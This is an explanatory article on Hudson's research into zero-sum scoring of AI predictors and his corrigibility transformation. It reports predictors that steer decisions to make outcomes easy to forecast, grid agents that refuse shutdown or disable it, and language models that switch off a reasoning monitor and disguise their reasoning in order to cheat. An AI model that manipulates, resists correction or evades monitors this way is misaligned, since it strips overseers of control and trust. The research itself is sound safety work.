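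The last step rules out forecasts that make the best action look worse than it is. If one predictor gives such a forecast, another can report the truth about that action. No other action looks better, so the decision maker takes the best one and the honest predictor again scores above zero. The only forecasts left identify the best action and describe it correctly.

The guarantee is weaker for the actions not taken, since their forecasts do not enter the score. A predictor gains nothing by misreporting them, but it may not lose anything. Misreporting has a limit, though, because a competitor can exploit a very bad forecast. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose B gives action 2 a 1% chance when the truth is 25%. A can report slightly more than 50%, so that the decision maker takes action 2, and still score much better than B.

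Under the log score, this threat rules out forecasts for action 2 below about 8%, and a forecast above 50% would make the decision maker take action 2. That leaves a range of about 8% to 50%. If the true chance were 45%, the range would shrink to roughly 40% to 50%, so the forecasts are most reliable for actions that are nearly as good as the best one.

Hudson found a decision rule that makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium. If the predictors disagree about any action, the decision maker takes one they disagree about. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best. But the slightest error or noise in a forecast creates a disagreement, so the decision maker could take an arbitrarily bad action. With the optimistic rule, small errors generally lead to an action close to the best.

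### Averages, large choices and random choices

A decision maker who sees two conflicting forecasts may be unwilling to ignore the less favourable one. With exactly two predictors, the decision maker can average the forecasts instead, and the main result still holds if their preferences satisfy a condition called independence. Under independence, someone who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it after mixing the same third prospect into both. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this condition.

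Averaging can fail with three predictors because one may be unable to outweigh the other two. Suppose action 1 succeeds 60% of the time and action 2 succeeds 55% of the time. All three predictors report 55% for action 2 but falsely report that action 1 is certain to fail. Even if one of them switches to forecasting certain success for action 1 and certain failure for action 2, the averages are 33% and 37%, so the decision maker still takes action 2 and the false forecast for action 1 is never tested. The predictors would fix this if they could coordinate their corrections, but the simplest solution is to use only two predictors.

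Hudson also proved that only zero-sum scoring can provide these incentives. The 2024 version states this for every symmetric scoring rule that leads to the best action in equilibrium. This is too broad, since one could change the scores for a combination of forecasts that never occurs in equilibrium, and the rule would still lead to the best action. Hudson's forum account adds the missing condition, that honesty must be strictly best for whichever action the decision maker takes. The AAAI version includes this condition in its definitions. It also allows an extra term in the score that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts, which does not affect incentives.

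Hudson concludes that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to deliberately build in the competition. This conclusion follows for symmetric rules, but the theorem does not cover schemes that reward good outcomes.

In practice, actions are rarely specific enough to prevent a forecast from influencing how they are carried out. Hudson's example is a diner who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. The forecast does not specify the dish, so it can still influence the order. A diner who is led to expect a poor meal, for example, might choose something cheap. More detailed options leave less room for influence, but there may be an enormous number of them.

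The decision maker can search the options by repeated halving. They split the options into two groups, ask the predictors what would happen if the search continued within each group, keep the better group and repeat. Searching a thousand options takes ten comparisons. The last comparison is between two single actions, where the main theorem applies. Predictors that anticipate this will forecast each larger group as if it contained only its best action, so the incentives hold at every step.

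An even shorter method needs one forecast outside the competition. A predictor with an ordinary score first forecasts which option the decision maker will choose. The decision maker then needs only one comparison, between that option and all the rest as a group.

Sometimes a developer needs honest forecasts for actions that nobody takes. Hudson considers training an AI that proposes many actions when only one can be tried, so forecasts have to replace the results of the others. If those forecasts favour predictable actions, training will teach the AI to propose actions that are easy to predict instead of the ones the developer wants.

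Random choice solves this too, and competition makes it much less dangerous than in the scheme of Chen and colleagues. The decision maker can choose at random only among actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, and can give all but the best a tiny probability. Under mild conditions, the forecasts for every action that could be chosen are honest in equilibrium, and each action has the same probability of being chosen as if the decision maker had known the truth. One condition is that a better forecast for an action must not remove it from the draw. For the excluded actions, the decision maker learns only that they are bad enough to exclude.

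Hudson also applied competition to unconditional forecasts. One predictor, selected in advance, announces a forecast. The others see it and make their own, which stay hidden until the outcome is known. In the fundraising example, if the first predictor announces 80%, the probability becomes 72.5%, so a competitor can forecast 72.5% and win by 0.011 on average under the quadratic score. The first predictor therefore does best by announcing a fixed point, if one exists.

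The amount a predictor would lose by exaggerating is the divergence that Boeken and colleagues penalise. When two predictors compete, the competitor's forecast provides the comparison, so one outcome is enough if the competitor knows the true probability.

Competition also removes any preference between fixed points. In the bank example, all three honest forecasts give every predictor an expected score of zero, so no predictor gains by causing a bank run. Hudson considers this a second-best solution because no predictor gains by preventing one either. An honest fixed point may no longer be an equilibrium if the organisers wait until the predictors have made their forecasts before choosing at random which one to publish.

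### Comparison with markets and debate

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each action and the organisers cancel trades on the actions not taken. Chen and colleagues illustrate the incentive problem with a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader who believes A's true chance is 70%, and agrees with the forecast for B, can profit only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore has a reason to push the forecast for B below 70% so that the manager hires A.

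Caspar Oesterheld, who led the 2023 paper on single predictors, described Hudson and Treutlein's proposal as essentially Hanson's design with two changes. First, nobody subsidises the market by paying traders to improve on an initial forecast. In the manager's case, the initial forecast was worse for A than for B, which created the reason to prefer A. Second, the decision maker goes by the more favourable forecast instead of the market average. The predictors also report at the same time, whereas traders in a market can respond to one another.

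Debate is another safety proposal that sets AI systems against each other. Two systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner, so a persuasive falsehood can win. In Hudson and Treutlein's scheme, the real outcome determines the scores, so persuasion doesn't help a system win. The decision maker still has to understand the forecasts, which may cover thousands of outcomes. Hudson has suggested that debate could help here, with two systems taking turns to group the outcomes and point out differences that might change the decision.

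### Oesterheld's objection

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer had already studied how much a decision maker can learn from one predictor. They considered a firm that asks an expert what to do, follows the advice and pays the expert according to the result. They proved that if the firm wants good advice, it can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected utility (how good its results will be on average), but nothing more. In particular, the firm cannot also reward an accurate forecast of the individual outcomes.

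Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to lead to one bad outcome. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast scores 0.1 for the first action and 1 for the second, so the expert would recommend the second.

The schemes that work all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the firm's project. Owning shares gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the price reaches what a share is worth, which reveals the project's expected value. With several experts, the firm must not let any of them bet against the project, because they would then profit from bad advice.

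Oesterheld pointed out that a decision maker with two predictors could divide the work between them. The first predictor recommends an action and receives payment in proportion to how good the result is. The second forecasts the outcome of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. It cannot change the recommendation, so it has no reason to misreport. Like competition between the predictors, this produces the best action and an honest forecast of its results, so Oesterheld asked what advantage competition had.

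Hudson replied that competition does not require anyone to specify the decision maker's utility function, the formula for how good each outcome is. If people could write down the right one, they could train an AI to maximise it and would not need predictors. Oesterheld answered that his method does not require this either, because the decision maker only has to judge the one outcome that happens and pay accordingly. Under Hudson's method, the decision maker has to compare whole distributions over possible outcomes. Oesterheld thought this was much harder because the distributions are huge and people reason badly about risk.

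Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the full distribution than to let a utility function effectively make the choice. Oesterheld replied that a decision maker can also inspect distributions under his approach, so this is no reason to prefer competition. He also worried that judging people's reactions to distributions would strengthen the incentive to find actions whose forecasts merely look good.

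Oesterheld granted that competition has one clear advantage: it works for any consistent ranking of distributions, while his method works for someone who wants the highest expected utility. For example, a decision maker could rank every action with more than a 1% chance of disaster below every action with less, whatever the possible benefits. Oesterheld did not think this advantage very important, because he found expected utility a much more plausible goal.

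Hudson's paper contains a stronger reply, which is that rewarding a predictor for good results can fail if the chosen action changes what the decision maker values or their ability to report it. A predictor whose reward depends on a person's rating has an incentive to recommend actions that lead to a high rating, including bribing or threatening that person. Zero-sum predictors have no such incentive, since their scores depend only on accuracy. But under Oesterheld's division of labour, the two predictors remain honest when they know different things, whereas Hudson's theorem assumes that they have the same information.

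## Experiments, unequal predictors and the turn to corrigibility, 2024 to 2026

Hudson's theorem assumes predictors that maximize their scores. He ran two small experiments to see whether trained neural networks would behave the same way. He paid for the work with $33,200 raised in 2023, mainly from Hubinger, through Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects. The project page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, proposed four months of work on a paper.

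The project took eleven months. Hudson had planned to have the experiments run by part-time volunteers he was mentoring. That arrangement produced nothing he could use, so he learned enough machine learning to run the experiments himself. He called the setback entirely his own fault.

### Two experiments in a toy world

Hudson built a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probability of each outcome, given the action and the situation. A simulated decision maker with random preferences used the more favourable forecast wherever the forecasts differed. It then chose an action using a softmax, a formula that gives every action some probability and more promising actions a higher one.

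Hudson trained models to forecast the outcomes under the log score. He deliberately let the gradient pass through the decision maker's choice, so that training also rewarded a model for steering that choice. He needed the softmax for this because a decision maker who always takes the best-looking action usually does not react to a tiny change in a forecast, which leaves no gradient to follow.

If D(a) is the probability that the decision maker takes action a, a single predictor's expected score is the sum over all actions of

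D(a) × S(pₐ, qₐ).

A model can raise this sum by forecasting better, which raises S, or by shifting D towards actions with high scores. Under the zero-sum rule, the sum becomes

D(a) × [S(pₐ, qₐ) − S(p′ₐ, qₐ)],

where p′ is the competitor's forecast. If the competitor makes exactly the same forecasts, the bracket is zero for every action, so shifting D gains nothing.

Hudson set up the competition in two ways, and neither required a second model. In the first, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself, which made identical forecasts. In the second, he used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model, and trained each against the other.

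The first experiment compared both zero-sum versions with ordinary scoring. Ordinary scoring produced the highest accuracy on the action that the decision maker took, so a developer who compared the models on that measure would have picked the manipulative one. Accuracy across all eight actions rose at first under ordinary scoring and then fell sharply, and from that point the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, both kinds of accuracy rose and utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

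The manipulation also reinforced itself. The worse a model's forecast for an action, the more it gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action. Training then discouraged corrections to the forecast that would make the action more likely.

The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate, and compared three ways of training this out of them. The first was a stop-gradient on the decision maker's choice, which removes the reward for steering that choice. The second, competition against an identical copy, worked about as well, as the formula above implies. The third, the dropout version, removed manipulation faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and higher utility.

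The evidence for this last advantage is weaker than it looks. The dropout version was significantly better than the stop-gradient but not significantly better than the identical copy, although the stop-gradient and the identical copy train a model in nearly the same way. Hudson has offered two explanations for the advantage, both speculative. In the first version of the paper, Hudson suggested that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. The later explanation is that small disagreements give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get an action taken, which lets training progress again.

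The results hardly changed when Hudson used average forecasts, the Brier score or more than two forecasts. They also held when the decision maker considered only the better half of the actions, and when Hudson trained the models on historical data first.

### What the experiments leave open

Hudson built the incentive to manipulate into the training, so the experiments cannot show whether ordinary training would produce manipulation. He thought it could arise in several ways, for example if market competition favours the best-scoring models or if developers build powerful models without using gradients.

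The experiments don't test any of these. They also don't show that competition would work in a large model or with real data, and Hudson named real data as a useful next step. Because the softmax gives every action some chance of being taken, the main runs are closer to his results on random choice than to his main theorem.

Hudson thought the theory mattered more than the experiments. He intended it for AI systems that pursue goals more deliberately than the models of 2024 did, and he expected experiments on those models to reveal little about such systems. For that reason he was not enthusiastic about larger experiments, although he accepted that they might expose problems that don't appear in small models. His reason is weaker now that leading models work as agents.

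Hudson suggested one experiment to draw attention to the problem. A developer would repeatedly select the best-scoring predictors until they learned to manipulate, then use their forecasts to train another model with human feedback. He expected the second model to learn to favour predictability.

Hudson also suggested a way to use the method in practice. Human decisions are too expensive to collect on the scale that training requires, so older AI models could make large numbers of simple, made-up decisions instead, which developers would mix into a new model's training. The new model might learn to be honest only in such exercises, though he thought that would be a somewhat unnatural lesson for it to draw.

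### When one predictor knows more

The zero-sum rule works because a change of action helps or hurts both predictors equally. This stops being true if one predictor knows more than the other about some actions.

In Hudson and Treutlein's example, a user chooses a film by its predicted rating. One predictor tailors its forecasts closely to the user. The other does much the same for most films but always predicts with certainty that the user will give *Pulp Fiction* a rating of zero. The first predictor gains if the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, because its competitor is most wrong about that film.

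Suppose the user has a 40% chance of liking *Pulp Fiction* and a 60% chance of liking the best alternative. Both predictors know the 60% figure, but only the better one knows the 40% figure, and its competitor is certain that the user will hate *Pulp Fiction*. If both report what they believe, the user watches the alternative and each predictor scores zero. If the better predictor instead gives *Pulp Fiction* a 61% chance, the user watches it. This forecast is far too high, but the competitor's forecast of 0% is worse, so the better predictor gains about 0.23 on average under the quadratic score. The competitor has no reason to prevent this because it expects to win.

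In the extreme case, one predictor has no information and gives every outcome the same probability, so its score is the same whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the other predictor's score leaves the other predictor with the same incentive to mislead as it would have alone.

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would keep predictors honest when each has private information. A major difficulty is that a predictor gains by reporting what would happen if the decision maker chose an action, and that choice depends partly on the other predictor's forecast. Learning that the decision maker chose the action therefore reveals something about what the other predictor knows.

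His practical remedy is to use two copies of the same model with the same information. This requires the model to follow causal decision theory, which means choosing by what its own decision causes. Such a model treats the other copy's forecast as fixed, even though the copy will reason in the same way. A model that expected its copy to match whatever it reported would expect a score of zero for any forecast, so honesty would have no advantage. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that a model follows causal decision theory and keeps doing so.

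Two separate models of similar ability might also be good enough for a while. Each would have trouble predicting the other's weaknesses and would gain little even if it succeeded, so manipulation might not be worth the risk. Hudson did not expect this to hold for very powerful models.

In his final report to donors, Hudson wrote that private information had made no difference in the toy world. The evidence is the dropout version, in which the two forecasts disagreed and the model still became more honest. But dropout makes the forecasts disagree at random, so neither has a lasting advantage that the model could learn to exploit. The film example depends on such an advantage, so the experiment is only weak evidence about that case.

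Suppose predictors start with the same beliefs, receive different private information and then make repeated public forecasts. Hudson also conjectured that some combination of scoring rule and decision rule would lead them all to the beliefs they would have if they pooled their information. The hard part is ruling out strategic forecasts, because a predictor might mislead the others in an early round to benefit from their larger mistakes later.

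By the end of the project, Hudson doubted that any rule could make predictors with private information honest from the start. He told donors that a theoretical solution probably did not exist without unrealistic assumptions. He thought any progress was more likely to come from a proof that ordinary zero-sum training is good enough than from a more complicated mechanism.

### A goal that accepts correction

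The same report mentioned that honest conditional predictions might have other uses in AI safety, particularly for systems that learn as they act. Hudson's next major paper, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), relies on one such use. The paper proposes a way to change almost any goal so that an AI pursuing it has no reason to resist correction. Hudson first released it in October 2025, and it appeared the next year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

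Developers may need to change an AI's goal because they specified it badly, the AI learned it wrongly or they changed their minds. But the AI has a reason to prevent the change, because it is less likely to achieve its present goal if that goal is replaced. Hudson counts shutdown as a change of goal too. He calls a goal corrigible if the best actions for achieving it would be the same even if requests sent through the approved channels could never change it. An AI that would act differently in that case is choosing some of its actions to influence the requests.

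His main example is a grid in which an AI has to reach a target. On the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. The designers want the AI to go straight to the target and shut down if asked. By default, it goes straight to the target but refuses to shut down. If they forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests.

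The transformation has four steps:

1. The AI receives its whole reward for an action as soon as it chooses the action. The reward is a prediction of how much the original goal would gain in the long run. The AI no longer plans ahead, but the prediction still favours actions that protect the goal.
2. The AI gains the ability to refuse any update at no cost. Pressing the button is now a waste of time, since refusing achieves the same thing for free.
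3. The reward for every action becomes the predicted gain if the AI refused updates, whether or not it really refuses. This makes the AI indifferent between refusing and accepting.
4. A fixed bonus for accepting breaks the tie.

Suppose the target is worth 32 points and loses 5% of its value with every move. The direct route takes ten moves and the detour takes four more. The tile triggers a request 90% of the time, and the bonus is 8. The table treats each route as a single choice.

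| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The AI prefers the direct route under both goals, but it would refuse a request under the original goal and accept one under the transformed goal. The AI receives the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

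Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the AI performs as well as before until someone requests an update. The proof covers goals that place no value on their own survival. The performance result also needs his main condition, roughly that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the AI has. The condition fails if people can tell which goal an AI has and treat it differently as a result. Hudson expects this would usually help the corrigible AI, because people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

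Hudson notes in a footnote that the transformation discourages an AI from blocking updates only if it would have to give something up to do so. If it would lose nothing, the AI is indifferent to blocking them. Developers would have to make sure that interfering with the update channels always requires the AI to give something up.

A corrigible AI might also build another AI that is not corrigible. Hudson extends the transformation with a penalty for doing so, but this assumes that someone can list the actions that create such systems. He leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

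Hudson's method requires the AI to predict its future reward, and he links this step to his earlier research. In practice, a part of the network called the critic would learn to make this prediction. A critic trained for accuracy could mislead the rest of the system into choosing actions that are easy to predict, which is the problem Othman and Sandholm described. Hudson suggests making two critics, or two copies of one, compete under the zero-sum rule. His experiments used a single critic, so they did not test this combination.

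### Testing the transformation

Hudson first tested the method in a grid with two shutdown tiles, one connected to an approved channel and one not. He wanted the agent to disable only the unconnected one. He trained each type of agent 64 times, and the table shows what the agents did when both tiles were active.

| Training | Accepted approved shutdown | Refused it | Pressed the button to disable it |
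|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The tile sent a request only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum. When the approved channel was inactive, the transformed agents reached the target in every run.

In a second grid, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered a request to collect only ripe fruit from then on. Transformed agents accepted the request in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so almost as often where fruit was plentiful, but in only 74% of tests where it was scarce. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid the fruit that triggered requests. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 of these, compared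 with 7.8 for ordinary agents.

The third experiment gave three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them to cheat, and said that another model would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected the plan. When the models could switch this monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average, compared with 1% when a prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1% with that prompt, while the rate of successful cheating stayed at about 90%.

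This last result is much less informative than the grids. The prompt told the models to think and write as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it. A model that follows instructions would leave the monitor on regardless of the incentives the transformation creates. Hudson did not include a prompt that simply told the models to leave the monitor on, which would have shown whether the transformation added anything. He acknowledges that a model would probably learn the goal more robustly from training, and leaves that test for later.

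He also admits that corrigibility alone does not make an AI safe. An AI could do great damage before anyone asks it to stop, or block shutdown as an unintended side effect. Whoever controls the update channels could also replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests.

### Principled Agents

Hudson has since founded Principled Agents, a research nonprofit where he works with Baram Sosis and Artem Petrov. They are trying to define mathematically a goal that stays safe however hard an AI pursues it. Their current target is the approval of fully informed people whom the AI has not manipulated. The AI should pursue this approval corrigibly and conservatively. They next plan to work on giving an AI reasons to prefer actions that people can reverse.

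Principled Agents started with £132,000 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and later received $20,000 from the Corrigibility Research Fund. It spends just under $40,000 a month. In late October 2026 it expected these grants to run out at the end of November, and it was $448,250 short of its $500,000 goal for the following year. By late November donors had given $62,750 in total, enough for about a month and a half. The group wanted to hire one or two more researchers.

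It acknowledges that the whole project could fail if some crucial safety property can't be defined mathematically. It argues that people would then have to use improvised measures to align superintelligent systems, although partial progress would leave fewer problems to handle that way.

Several researchers commented on the Principled Agents funding page. Cecilia Wood, who works on economic theory and alignment at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in a personal capacity that few people combine Hudson's command of economics with his knowledge of AI safety. Max Harms, who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, praised the group for doing "real alignment work". Harms and Hudson have publicly debated their disagreements about corrigibility. Harms has argued that corrigibility should be the only goal of a potentially superintelligent AI, whereas Hudson adds it to other goals.

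Caroline Ellison, who approved the project for Manifund, called Hudson a strong researcher but thought the agenda was probably a long shot. She thought the best argument against funding it was that its staff might do more valuable work elsewhere. Another commenter credited Hudson with some progress on corrigibility but doubted whether applying his approach directly to reinforcement-learning experiments made sense.

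Treutlein, who plans to donate in 2027, thought the work had a small chance of having a very large impact. He advised Hudson to start testing his ideas early, using frontier models and realistic tasks, and wrote that Hudson was interested in doing so.
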